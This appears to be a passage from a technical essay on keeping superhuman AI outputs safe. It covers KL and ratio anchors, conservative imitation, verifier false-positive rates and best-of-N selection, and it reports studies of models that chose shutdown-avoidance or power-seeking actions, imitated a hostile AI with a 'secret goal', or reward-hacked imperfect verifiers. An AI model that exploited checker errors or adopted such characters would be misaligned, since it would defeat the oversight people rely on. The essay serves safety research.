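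The experiment supports most of the theoretical argument. The base model left a simple, unhelpful behaviour possible, and training produced and sustained it using little of the budget. The experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple *because* it maximises reward, since silence is simple whether or not it is rewarded. The resulting behaviour also wasn't dangerous. But the experiment shows that behaviour can get markedly worse even under a budget too small for most one-in-a-million outputs.

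### Taking the lowest plausible estimate

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already presented an imitator that avoids this fault. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human what to do.

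Suppose two models remain plausible. One gives action A a probability of 0.7 and action B 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator takes A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and asks for help the other 20% of the time. If one model gives a third action a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it zero, the imitator never takes it.

A parameter α controls which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. If α is small enough compared with the true model's initial weight, the true model very probably stays in the set forever. The lowest estimate among the plausible models then never exceeds the real human probability, so a system within K nats of this imitator is also within K nats of the human. If the human would never do something,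 a system with any finite KL budget can't do it either. After a new event, the program that switches to maximising reward makes different predictions from the true model, which triggers a request for help.

The 2021 paper illustrates this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. A client needed a recommendation at three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help at about 4% of those steps.

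In larger problems, nobody knows how to compute, or even closely approximate, the lowest estimate over all plausible models. An ensemble of separately trained networks might help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility. The designers also have to guess the true model's initial weight to set α, and someone has to be available to answer questions, though these become rarer with time.

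This repair also strengthens the objection to anchoring. An ordinary imitator may overestimate how often people produce both dangerous outputs and useful superhuman ones. Taking the lowest estimate removes both errors, so u can be no higher than the real human rate. Asking a human for help doesn't recover the lost outputs, because the human can't supply a proof that no human can find.

Cohen and colleagues concede that any KL anchor strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. They claim a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but not to the best possible performance. A KL budget still leaves some room above the human level. Avoiding the worse half of human moves at each of twenty steps, as in the earlier example, uses about 14 nats. A person who chose correctly at twenty difficult points in a research project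 would do unusually good work, although no single step would be strange.

The claim of decently superhuman performance is plausible, but no proof or experiment supports it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, proves that a cautious reinforcement learner with a human mentor at least approaches the mentor's level, but it gives only informal reasons to expect that the learner would "modestly exceed" a human. The only stronger performance guarantee known for such general settings was incompatible with safe behaviour.

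### When large errors in the score are too common

Even if the prior were a perfect copy of human behaviour, a KL anchor could fail because of errors in the proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats this reward as the sum of an output's true value V and an error X. Whether the anchor fails in this way depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *light-tailed* if its probability falls at least exponentially as its size increases, as with a bell curve. It is *heavy-tailed* if its probability falls more slowly than any exponential, as with large gains and losses in financial markets.

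If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the prior. Suppose errors larger than x have a prior probability of 1/x³. A system could behave like the prior except that, one time in a thousand, it picks an output whose error exceeds a million. This raises its average reward by at least 1,000, with a KL divergence of about 0.03 nats. If it instead picks an error above a billion one time in a million, the average reward still rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.00005 nats.

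The average true value hardly moves if V is light-tailed, because a tiny KL budget can't shift the average of such a quantity much. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

A ratio cap prevents the reward from growing without limit. In this example, errors above a million have a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A cap of a million lets that probability rise to at most 10⁻¹², so these errors add less than two millionths to the average reward. In general, a cap of 1/q lets the average size of the errors grow by at most a factor of 1/q, by the same reasoning as Taylor's theorem on hidden costs.

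But a ratio cap doesn't ensure that the system finds valuable outputs. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the chosen outputs falls back to the prior's average as the threshold rises and q shrinks. A quantilizer with a tiny q therefore gains almost nothing over the prior, even though a moderate q gives some improvement.

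For example, suppose that one output in a million is worth 100 and one in a trillion is worth 1,000. With the errors above, one output in a million is overrated by more than 100 and one in a billion by more than 1,000. Ignoring outputs that combine some value with some error, about half of the outputs that score over 100 are as good as they look, but only about one in a thousand of those that score over 1,000 are. Useful outputs are therefore hardest to find when they are rarest, which is also when a small q is most needed. The anchor can't correct this because the errors are in the score.

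Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of true value. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the anchor's probability for each output by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). The score is true value V plus error X, so this factor is proportional to e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the policy shifts towards high true value as much as it would without errors. As β falls towards zero, the average true value grows without limit if V has no upper limit.

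In practice, errors are probably not independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a bell curve and the score is accurate for very good and very bad outputs but has large errors for mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value, but as scores get higher, the outputs that receive them are eventually all mediocre ones that the score overrates.

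The researchers tested two open-source reward models, trained to predict human ratings. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, and the one ambiguous case involved random tokens. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A system that used the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from its anchor by more than 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03, a large divergence for so small a gain. The search covered only a small part of the possible sequences, and rewards that depend on events in the world, such as trading profits, may behave differently.

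The theorem about unlimited reward again shows only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence, which might also raise true value. They worry more about a fixed KL limit, under which they expect a system with a very high reward to sacrifice quality before it gives up rare, extreme errors. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this failure but may misstate the goal. For example, a trading system whose reward caps gains and losses has no incentive to avoid ruin. A verifier that only accepts or rejects outputs scores them 0 or 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed, but it can still misjudge which outputs to accept.

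### Whose work a rare output imitates

A model trained to predict text has to account for who might have written it. Jermyn noted that searching for ever rarer samples may eventually turn up an AI pretending to be a human biologist. One reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* thought this kind of weakness mattered more than the statistical tradeoff between power and safety, because the training data itself may not be safe.

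Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with chess. The most likely author of an exceptionally strong game was an exceptional human player in 1990, but almost certainly a computer by 2022. Similarly, a prompt that implies work beyond any human's ability makes an AI author more likely, and that AI might be hostile. They also asked GPT-3.5 to write an article about the future of AI, and it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, because the model's further training might have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

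Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to there already being a hostile AI that would plant whatever text the prompt describes. If a human would produce the requested work one time in a hundred, the hostile AI is a thousand times less likely than a human to be the author, but if a human would produce it only one time in a million, the hostile AI is ten times more likely. Harder requests therefore raise d/u, because u shrinks while d stays at about one in 100,000.

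This matters even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write, and nobody should trust that researcher's advice. They also point out that predicting the work of future AI systems is safe if those systems are likely to be safe, but in that case the predictions are less needed.

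They consider several remedies:

- **Describe a world with less advanced AI.** The prompt could mention a disaster that destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But this can't push the probability of a hostile AI below the probability that one already exists and has faked the evidence.
- **Remove AI-written text from the training data.** A model might then learn never to predict an AI author. However, some AI text could slip through, and a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.
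- **Divide the work into many easier requests.** Each request would be more plausible for a human author. But if each answer independently has a probability p of imitating a hostile AI, about 1/p requests are enough to expect one such answer. Feeding answers back into later prompts makes the whole sequence less plausible as human work.
- **Ask for less.** Developers could try prompts for increasingly impressive work and stop when the results no longer improve, since going further adds risk without any benefit.

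They conclude that prompting a predictive model is essentially never safe for work that no conceivable human society could do, so they accept the human ceiling described earlier.

The argument assumes that a model carefully weighs the evidence for each possible author, and that developers have little influence over which one it imitates. Evidence from current models is mixed. Marks and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with the beginning of a thought about its "secret goal", and it continued with a plan to make paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock goal of rogue AIs in stories and thought experiments, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that Anthropic's later training encouraged it. The model can evidently imitate a hostile AI character, although the prompt had already suggested that it had a secret goal.

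The same work supports a more hopeful view. Post-training seems to select a character that the base model could already imitate, and Marks and colleagues cite research that places the usual assistant character close to helpful human professionals. Developers may therefore have some control over which character the model imitates. If dangerous characters come from human writing, they should also have familiar motives, such as ambition or resentment, that researchers can recognise more easily.

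Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how far training data can change the AI that a model imitates in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, including a bad one that served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power. The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% when they removed most discussion of AI, and 9% when they added documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text.

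The benefit extended to topics that the added documents did not cover, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. It also persisted after further training as an assistant. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was then 9%, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Average performance on seven ability tests fell by at most four percentage points. Documents about badly behaved AI had a weaker effect. They raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the topics they covered and made no difference on the others. After assistant training, the model trained on these documents behaved better than the ordinary one.

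These results are the best reply so far to the argument about the imitated author, because they suggest that developers can lower d without lowering u much. But the improvement was about fivefold to sevenfold, and in the calculation above d would have to fall ten-thousandfold to bring d/u from 10 to 0.001. Tice and colleagues also measured how small models chose between two written options, not how models attempted work beyond human ability.

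The character of a superhuman AI may be harder to change. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's concern that the problem could become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AI, because the prior for such systems appears much more negative. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger recalls a talk in early 2024 in which he gave a personal estimate of a 10 to 15% chance that reinforcement learning on pre-trained models would inadvertently select misaligned characters with catastrophic results. A good imitation of a deceptive superhuman author would be harder to recognise as misaligned than a paperclip-maker, because it would, by design, read like the work of a trustworthy author.

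## What the mathematics of verifiers adds

A verifier judges an output by its content, so it can separate outputs that an anchor treats alike. This gives methods that use a verifier an advantage over pure imitation. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compared methods that copy expert solutions with a simple method that lets a model try the problems and rewards its successes. They proved that the performance gap grows with the square root of the compute available for each answer, as training data and compute both increase. However, whether a verifier can find outputs as rare as one in a million depends on how often it makes mistakes.

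### What share of accepted outputs are useful

Suppose a developer draws outputs from the prior and keeps those that a verifier accepts. For simplicity, assume that the verifier accepts every useful output. The chance that a single draw is useful and passes is then u. The chance that it is useless and passes is (1 − u − d)e, and the chance that it is dangerous and passes is df. The total chance of passing is

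A = u + (1 − u − d)e + df.

By Bayes' rule, the accepted outputs consist of

- a useful share of u/A,
- a useless share of (1 − u − d)e/A, and
- a dangerous share of df/A.

Setting danger aside (d = 0), suppose u is one in a million. If e is one in ten thousand, a million draws contain on average one useful output and about 100 useless ones that pass, so only about 1% of accepted outputs are real solutions. If e is one in a million, about half are, and if e is one in a billion, 99.9% are. The false positive rate therefore has to be well below the frequency of useful outputs, and a verifier that is wrong once in ten thousand times is of very little use for this task.

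*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and adds the average number of draws needed for each accepted output, which is 1/A. The verifier with e at one in ten thousand accepts an output after about 9,900 draws on average, while the one with e at one in a billion takes about a million. A developer who doesn't know e could easily mistake the faster results for better ones.

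Verifiers also reject good outputs. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that verifiers for mathematics benchmarks often accept only some of the valid answers. If a verifier accepts one useful output in ten, e has to be ten times lower to keep the same share of real solutions among accepted outputs, and finding one takes ten times as many draws. This could be a particular problem for superhuman work, since a verifier may reject a solution unlike any it was built for.

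### Small tests reveal little about rare outputs

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws N outputs and returns a random one of those that pass. In the symbols used here, its chance of returning a useful output is

(u/A) × (1 − (1 − A)ᴺ).

The first factor is the useful share of accepted outputs, and the second is the chance that at least one output passes. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so success levels off at u/A.

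| Draws (N) | Perfect verifier | e = one in a billion | e = one in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 63% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.0% |

The three verifiers are practically indistinguishable at 1,000 draws. Iyengar proves that if an imperfect verifier accepts the same share of correct outputs as a perfect one, its success rate is lower by at most N times e, so false positives have little effect on small searches. Dorner and colleagues prove a stronger result for verifiers that assign scores. Whatever accuracy a developer has observed up to some level of compute, some verifiers consistent with it would eventually reach 100% accuracy with more compute, and others would eventually fall to zero.

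Measuring e directly also takes many tests. If a verifier makes no mistakes on n useless outputs, the developer can be 95% confident only that e is below about 3/n. In the example, 99% of accepted outputs would be real solutions if e were below one in a hundred million, but showing that e is this low would take about 300 million useless outputs without an error. For error rates this low, developers usually need an argument about how the verifier works, such as that a proof checker applies a short list of known rules.

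### When many outputs share the same error

Using two verifiers lowers e, but how much depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each verifier passes one useless output in ten thousand. If their errors are independent, together they pass one in a hundred million, and about 99% of accepted outputs are real solutions. If a useless output that passes the first verifier has a one-in-ten chance of passing the second, together they pass one in a hundred thousand, and only about 9% of accepted outputs are real solutions.

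Iyengar found errors of this kind among eight language models that judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight models accepted the answer. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts from randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. Because the proportional increase was larger for wrong answers, a smaller share of the accepted answers were correct. A majority vote reinforces mistakes that most judges make and corrects only those that most judges avoid. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

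Errors are especially likely to coincide when the generator and the verifier rely on the same faulty information. *Verification Trap* (2026) describes this problem in programming tasks that contain a false premise. The verifier's evidence may favour programs that fit the premise, even when a correct program is among the candidates.

If the verifier scores answers and the system returns the one with the highest score, shared errors can make more sampling harmful. Suppose that one answer in ten is correct and scores 0.9, one in a thousand is wrong but has a flaw that makes the verifier score it 1.0, and the rest are wrong and score 0.5. A single draw is correct 10% of the time. The best of 50 is correct about 95% of the time, because the sample usually includes a correct answer and rarely includes one that scores 1.0. With 1,000 draws, accuracy falls to 37%, and with 10,000 it is almost zero.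 Running the verifier again on the same answers would not help, because it would give the same scores.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the reversal as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few draws, the group with the higher average score tends to win. With many, the group whose scores vary more does. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the best wrong answer catches up after roughly

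exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)

draws, where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the wrong answers' scores. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, they catch up after about 3,000 draws, but if it is 1.5, they catch up after about seven.

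The formula doesn't account for how rare correct answers are, so it is too optimistic about one-in-a-million outputs. A million draws would contain about one useful output, and the best of the useless ones would typically score almost five standard deviations above their average. The useful output would have to score higher than that to be selected.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the observation that when work is checked in stages, seemingly harmless errors in a learned verifier of partial answers can build up into catastrophic failures as the answer grows. For instance, if each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of going wrong unnoticed, only about 37% of complete answers are sound.

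### Checking for danger

A verifier that tests only whether an output is useful may not protect against dangerous ones. By definition, the dangerous outputs counted in d score as high as the useful ones, so the verifier would pass them all. For example, a test of whether a drug kills a virus doesn't show whether the drug also harms the patient.

The ratio of dangerous to useful outputs among those accepted is fd/u. If the verifier does not check for danger, f = 1 and the ratio stays at its prior value, d/u. In the table below, u is one in a million.

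| d | e | f | Useful share | Useless share | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One in ten thousand | 1 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| One in a million | One in a billion | 1 | 50% | 0.05% | 50% |
| One in a billion | One in a billion | 1 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One in a million | One in a billion | One in a thousand | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The verifier gets much better at rejecting useless outputs between the first row and the second, and the dangerous share rises from 1% to 50%. The number of dangerous outputs per million draws stays the same, but the useless ones that outnumbered them are gone. People may also trust the results more, because half of them now work as intended and the other half appear to.

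The last two rows show two ways to bring the dangerous share down to about 0.1%. Either dangerous outputs are a thousand times rarer than useful ones to begin with, or a safety check catches all but one in a thousand of them. If both hold, with d at one in a billion and f at one in a thousand, the dangerous share is about one in a million.

The false positive rate for useless outputs, e, therefore has to be small compared with u, which may be tiny. The rate for dangerous outputs, f, has to be small compared with u/d, so a check that is far too weak to find a rare solution may still be good enough for safety. The requirement on f gets stricter if harder requests raise d/u, as in the argument about imitated authors. If d is ten times u, a checker that tests only for usefulness leaves about 91% of accepted outputs dangerous, and f has to be one in ten thousand to bring that down to 0.1%.

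Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the stakes. If a useful output has value V and a disaster does harm L, the expected value of each accepted output is about V − f(d/u)L, provided useless outputs are few and fd is much smaller than u. If d equals u and L is 1,000 times V, the expected value is about zero when f is 0.1%. Repeated use also adds to the risk. If people act on 1,000 accepted outputs and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 63%.

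An experiment with simulated robots illustrates how a verifier's errors can affect safety more than usefulness. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares perfect and imperfect verifiers that choose among a robot's candidate actions. Across 60 cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 had these effects:

| | One candidate | 75, perfect verifier | 75, imperfect verifier |
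|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Safety violations | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The imperfect verifiers kept about half of the improvement in safe completion but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations. In one group of tasks, which the paper selected because it showed the problem strongly, violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates went from 30 to 75.

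### Choosing with an imperfect score

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how well any selection method can do when the score is only an estimate of an output's true value. Two quantities determine the answer. One is ε², the average squared error of the score over draws from the prior. The other is coverage, written C, which measures how much a target policy has to raise the probabilities of the outputs it uses:

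C = Σ π*(y) × π*(y)/π(y),

where π is the prior and π* is the target. A larger C means that the prior covers the target less well. For a target that always returns a useful output and keeps the prior's proportions among them, C is 1/u, or a million in the running example.

Their first result is a limit on every method. Whatever the method, there are cases in which it falls short of the target's average value by at least

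¼ √(Cε²).

If a verifier outputs only 0 or 1 and seldom rejects a useful output, ε² is close to e, so Cε² is about e/u. So e has to be well below u, which is the same rule that Bayes' theorem gave. With e at one in a hundred million, the limit is 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is higher than the 1% of bad outputs found earlier because the limit also covers graded scores, whose small errors may all fall on the outputs that matter.

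For best-of-N, they prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²),

if values lie between 0 and 1 and N is large enough compared with C. The first term falls as more draws make a good output likelier to appear. The second rises because more draws also give the system more chances to find an output that the score overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that this rise is real in some cases and not just a weakness of the bound. Even with the best choice of N, the shortfall can be about (Cε²)^(1/3), ignoring constants and logarithms, when the best possible is about (Cε²)^(1/2). If Cε² is one in a million, this is the difference between 1% and 0.1%.

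Best-of-N does nearly as well as possible, however, if the target doesn't have to raise any single output's probability by much more than C. This condition holds for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. For such tasks, the selection method matters less than the verifier's error rate and the choice of N.

To avoid the decline, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It maximises the score minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared change in the ratio between the system's probabilities and the prior's:

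½ Σ π(y) × (p(y)/π(y) − 1)²,

where p is the system's distribution. Since the formula uses the ratio itself and not its logarithm, large increases cost much more than under KL divergence. A chi-squared budget that allows a one-in-a-million output to become certain lets a one-in-a-billion output reach a probability of only about 3%, compared with about 70% under the equivalent KL budget.

The algorithm works as follows:

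1. Draw N outputs from the prior and score them.
2. Give each output a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The developer sets β, and the algorithm chooses λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Draw outputs again and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted, or the final draw if none is.

With scores between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as before. A KL penalty with the same β allows an increase by a factor of up to e^(1/β). For β = 0.05, the first limit is a factor of about 20 and the second is a factor of about 485 million.

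The shortfall is at most a constant times √(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β, and setting β to ε/√C reduces it to the best possible level, up to a constant factor. More draws never weaken this guarantee. But choosing that β requires knowing C and ε, and developers seldom do. Pessimism also does not keep the system close to human behaviour when useful outputs are rare. For example, if C is a million and ε² is one in a hundred million, the recommended β is one in ten million. The algorithm then needs at least ten million draws and can make an output about ten million times more likely.

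Huang and colleagues tested the method on school and competition mathematics and on college questions in mathematics and chemistry. They generated answers with several small language models and scored them with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for one of these language models, Mistral-7B, compared with a single draw. Best-of-N used 8,192 draws, and the pessimistic method used the best value of β that the researchers found.

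| Task | Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Smallest | −12% | +4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Largest | +64% | +53% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Smallest | −20% | +10% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Largest | +102% | +91% |

With the weak reward model, choosing the answer it scored highest was worse than not choosing at all, and pessimism prevented the loss. With the largest reward model, pessimism gave up some of the gain. Many of the differences across all the tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned β but kept N at 8,192. Most importantly for the objection to anchoring, the models could already solve many of these problems in one draw, so the tests provide little evidence about one-in-a-million solutions.

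### Adjusting caution to the scores

The better method depends on the reward model and the task, so *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes setting the degree of caution for each prompt according to how many outputs score close to the maximum. The paper assumes that, with scores between 0 and 1, the chance of scoring within g of the maximum is about g^(1/κ). About 32% of outputs then score above 0.9 if κ is 2, but only about one in ten billion does if κ is 0.1. The paper calls the first case heavy-tailed and the second light-tailed, although these terms earlier referred to the size of errors.

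Their first theorem bounds the shortfall in true value. The bound falls as the system's average score rises, but increases with

ε √(1 + D),

where D is a chi-squared divergence from the prior. Moving further from the prior is therefore worthwhile only if the gain in score exceeds the extra exposure to errors. They then compare a soft version of best-of-N, which weights each output by e^(score/λ), with the pessimistic method, whose weights rise in a straight line. In this comparison λ is a setting that makes selection more aggressive as it shrinks. When many outputs score near the top, the penalty for soft best-of-N grows in proportion to 1/λ² and the pessimistic method's only in proportion to 1/(λ + 1)², so pessimism is safer. When high scores are very rare, the penalties are about the same and soft best-of-N gains slightly more.

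Best-of-Tails covers both cases with a single family of weights:

(1 + (α − 1) × score/λ)^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes soft best-of-N, and at α = 2 it becomes the pessimistic method. Hsu and colleagues prove that these weights are optimal under a penalty on the Tsallis divergence, a family that runs from KL to chi-squared. In their analysis, α near 2 works better when many outputs score near the top, and α near 1 works better when few do.

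For each prompt, the algorithm draws N outputs and estimates κ from roughly the √N highest scores, with a standard statistical method called the Hill estimator. It then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts, and picks one of the N outputs at random according to the weights.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 draws on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended requests. Accuracy under best-of-N often rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails did better than both in some combinations of model, task and reward model, such as Mistral-7B on competition mathematics with a two-billion-parameter reward model. In others it only matched one of them. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 draws, that the formula for α is a heuristic, and that the method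 can go wrong when scores form several clusters.

The advice to be bold when high scores are rare doesn't extend to seeking superhuman outputs. The analysis keeps λ fixed as high scores become rarer, so the system stays close to the prior and gains very little. To find one-in-a-million outputs, a system would need a much smaller λ, and the penalty for errors would no longer be mild. The shape of the score distribution also doesn't show whether the rare high-scoring outputs are useful, overrated or dangerous. And an estimate based on the top 32 of 1,024 scores will almost never include a kind of output that appears once in a million draws.

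### Using an anchor and a verifier together

The error rates e and f are averages over the prior, and they describe a system's accepted outputs only if the candidates still come from something like the prior. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes a kind of dangerous output that has a prior probability of one in a quadrillion. A developer who samples a million times from the prior will almost certainly never see one. But a system trained hard to satisfy the verifier could learn to produce such an output every time, and the verifier would always pass it.

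An anchor limits this. Under a ratio cap of 1/q, the chance of a dangerous output that passes is at most fd/q, even if training has pushed the system towards the verifier's mistakes. Let u and d both be one in a million, and let the safety check pass one dangerous output in a thousand. Dangerous outputs that pass then have a prior probability of one in a billion. If the anchor is just loose enough to make useful outputs certain, the worst-case chance of a dangerous output that passes depends on the type of anchor:

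| Anchor | Highest chance of a dangerous output that passes |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| KL budget of 13.8 nats | About 70% |
| Chi-squared budget of 500,000 | About 3% |
| Ratio cap of one million | 0.1% |

Without the safety check, every entry in the table would be 100%, because d equals u. The check lets a developer who can tolerate a 0.1% chance of danger raise the ratio cap from 1,000 to a million, which increases the highest possible chance of a useful output from 0.1% to 100%. Each tenfold reduction in f allows a cap ten times higher at the same risk.

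The same limit applies to useless outputs. If e is one in a billion and the ratio cap is a million, the chance of a useless output that passes is at most 0.1%. These guarantees hold only while the measured error rates still apply, so developers have to measure e and f again after changing the model or the prompt. A stronger model may make mistakes that are harder to detect. Iyengar found, for instance, that fixed software tests wrongly pass a larger share of stronger models' errors.

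The anchor still restricts what the system can find, because a verifier can't accept an output that never appears. If a useful output has a prior probability of one in a trillion, a ratio cap of a million lets it appear at most once in a million attempts. The cap would have to be about a trillion to make that output likely. With d still at one in a million, f would then have to be one in a billion to keep the chance of danger at 0.1%.

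## Arguments over which superhuman outputs can be checked

The last section's calculations took the error rates e and f as given, but for some outputs nobody may be able to build a check with a low f, because the harm depends on facts that no reader could find in the output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this is true of any output powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI.

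### Yudkowsky's case against checking

One of his arguments is about consequences:

1. An output is good or bad because of what happens when people use it.
2. What happens depends on a large world that people only partly understand.
3. A very capable system understands parts of that world that people don't, and considers options that wouldn't occur to them.
4. Therefore people can't tell, by inspecting an output, whether its consequences will be good.

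Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could have studied its full design without understanding why cold air would come out, because they didn't know the physics. He expects that human minds also work in ways that would surprise people today.

The other argument is about a *pivotal act*, his term for an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is destroying all the GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power such an act would take.

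1. People can't carry out a pivotal act today.
2. An AI that makes one possible must therefore know something that people don't.
3. To check the AI's plan, people have to work out its effects from what they know.
4. Therefore people can't check any plan that would be pivotal, and any plan they can check is too weak.

Yudkowsky would accept a system that completed such a task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He claims that reading the output would not give anyone even that much assurance.

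Both arguments have gaps. The one about pivotal acts assumes that people who can't find an answer also can't recognise one. But people can check proposed factors of RSA-2048 by multiplying them, even if they don't know how to find the factors themselves, and a proof gives its readers the knowledge they lacked. In the air conditioner example, people in the thirteenth century could have built the machine and felt whether it cooled the air. People can test an output instead of predicting what it will do, provided that a failed test does little damage.

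The alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways. They could advance alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, produce convincing evidence of the risk, and use up the opportunities that a hostile AI would need to grow explosively. If many modest outputs add up, people only need to be able to check each one. Yudkowsky answers that safe, weak uses of AI don't stop a less careful developer from building something lethal a few months later. The two disagree mostly about how developers and governments would behave, and neither man offers much evidence about it.

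### Whether checking is easier than producing

Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about what people can check. He writes that in virtually every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. His main hopes don't depend on this point, and he accepts that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily intelligent AI maximise as hard as it could.

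John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the familiar examples are a biased sample. People often have in mind what computer scientists call NP problems, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking is easier than solving for them. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

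Christiano replied in the comments that this compares the easiest case of producing with the hardest case of checking. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller one. Similarly, he can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. Other readers suggested asking for a proof along with the program. Checking is provably easier for one kind of task. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato show that finding true statements about how programs behave is harder than checking statements that someone else has supplied.

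Wentworth answered that sending back unclear cases doesn't help against an adversary, who will look for cases that seem clear but aren't. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either.

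Christiano and Wentworth came closest to the real issue when they discussed software. Both accepted that writing a secure program is easier than establishing that an arbitrary program is secure. Christiano explained that an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere, while a defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone points it out, and that an AI can do this. He asked for examples of security flaws that remain hard to confirm after an explanation. The ones he had seen, from a contest for deceptive programs, were easy for laypeople to recognise. Wentworth said that people would seldom notice such examples even if they were common. He mentioned juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though each side's lawyer points out the flaws in the other's case.

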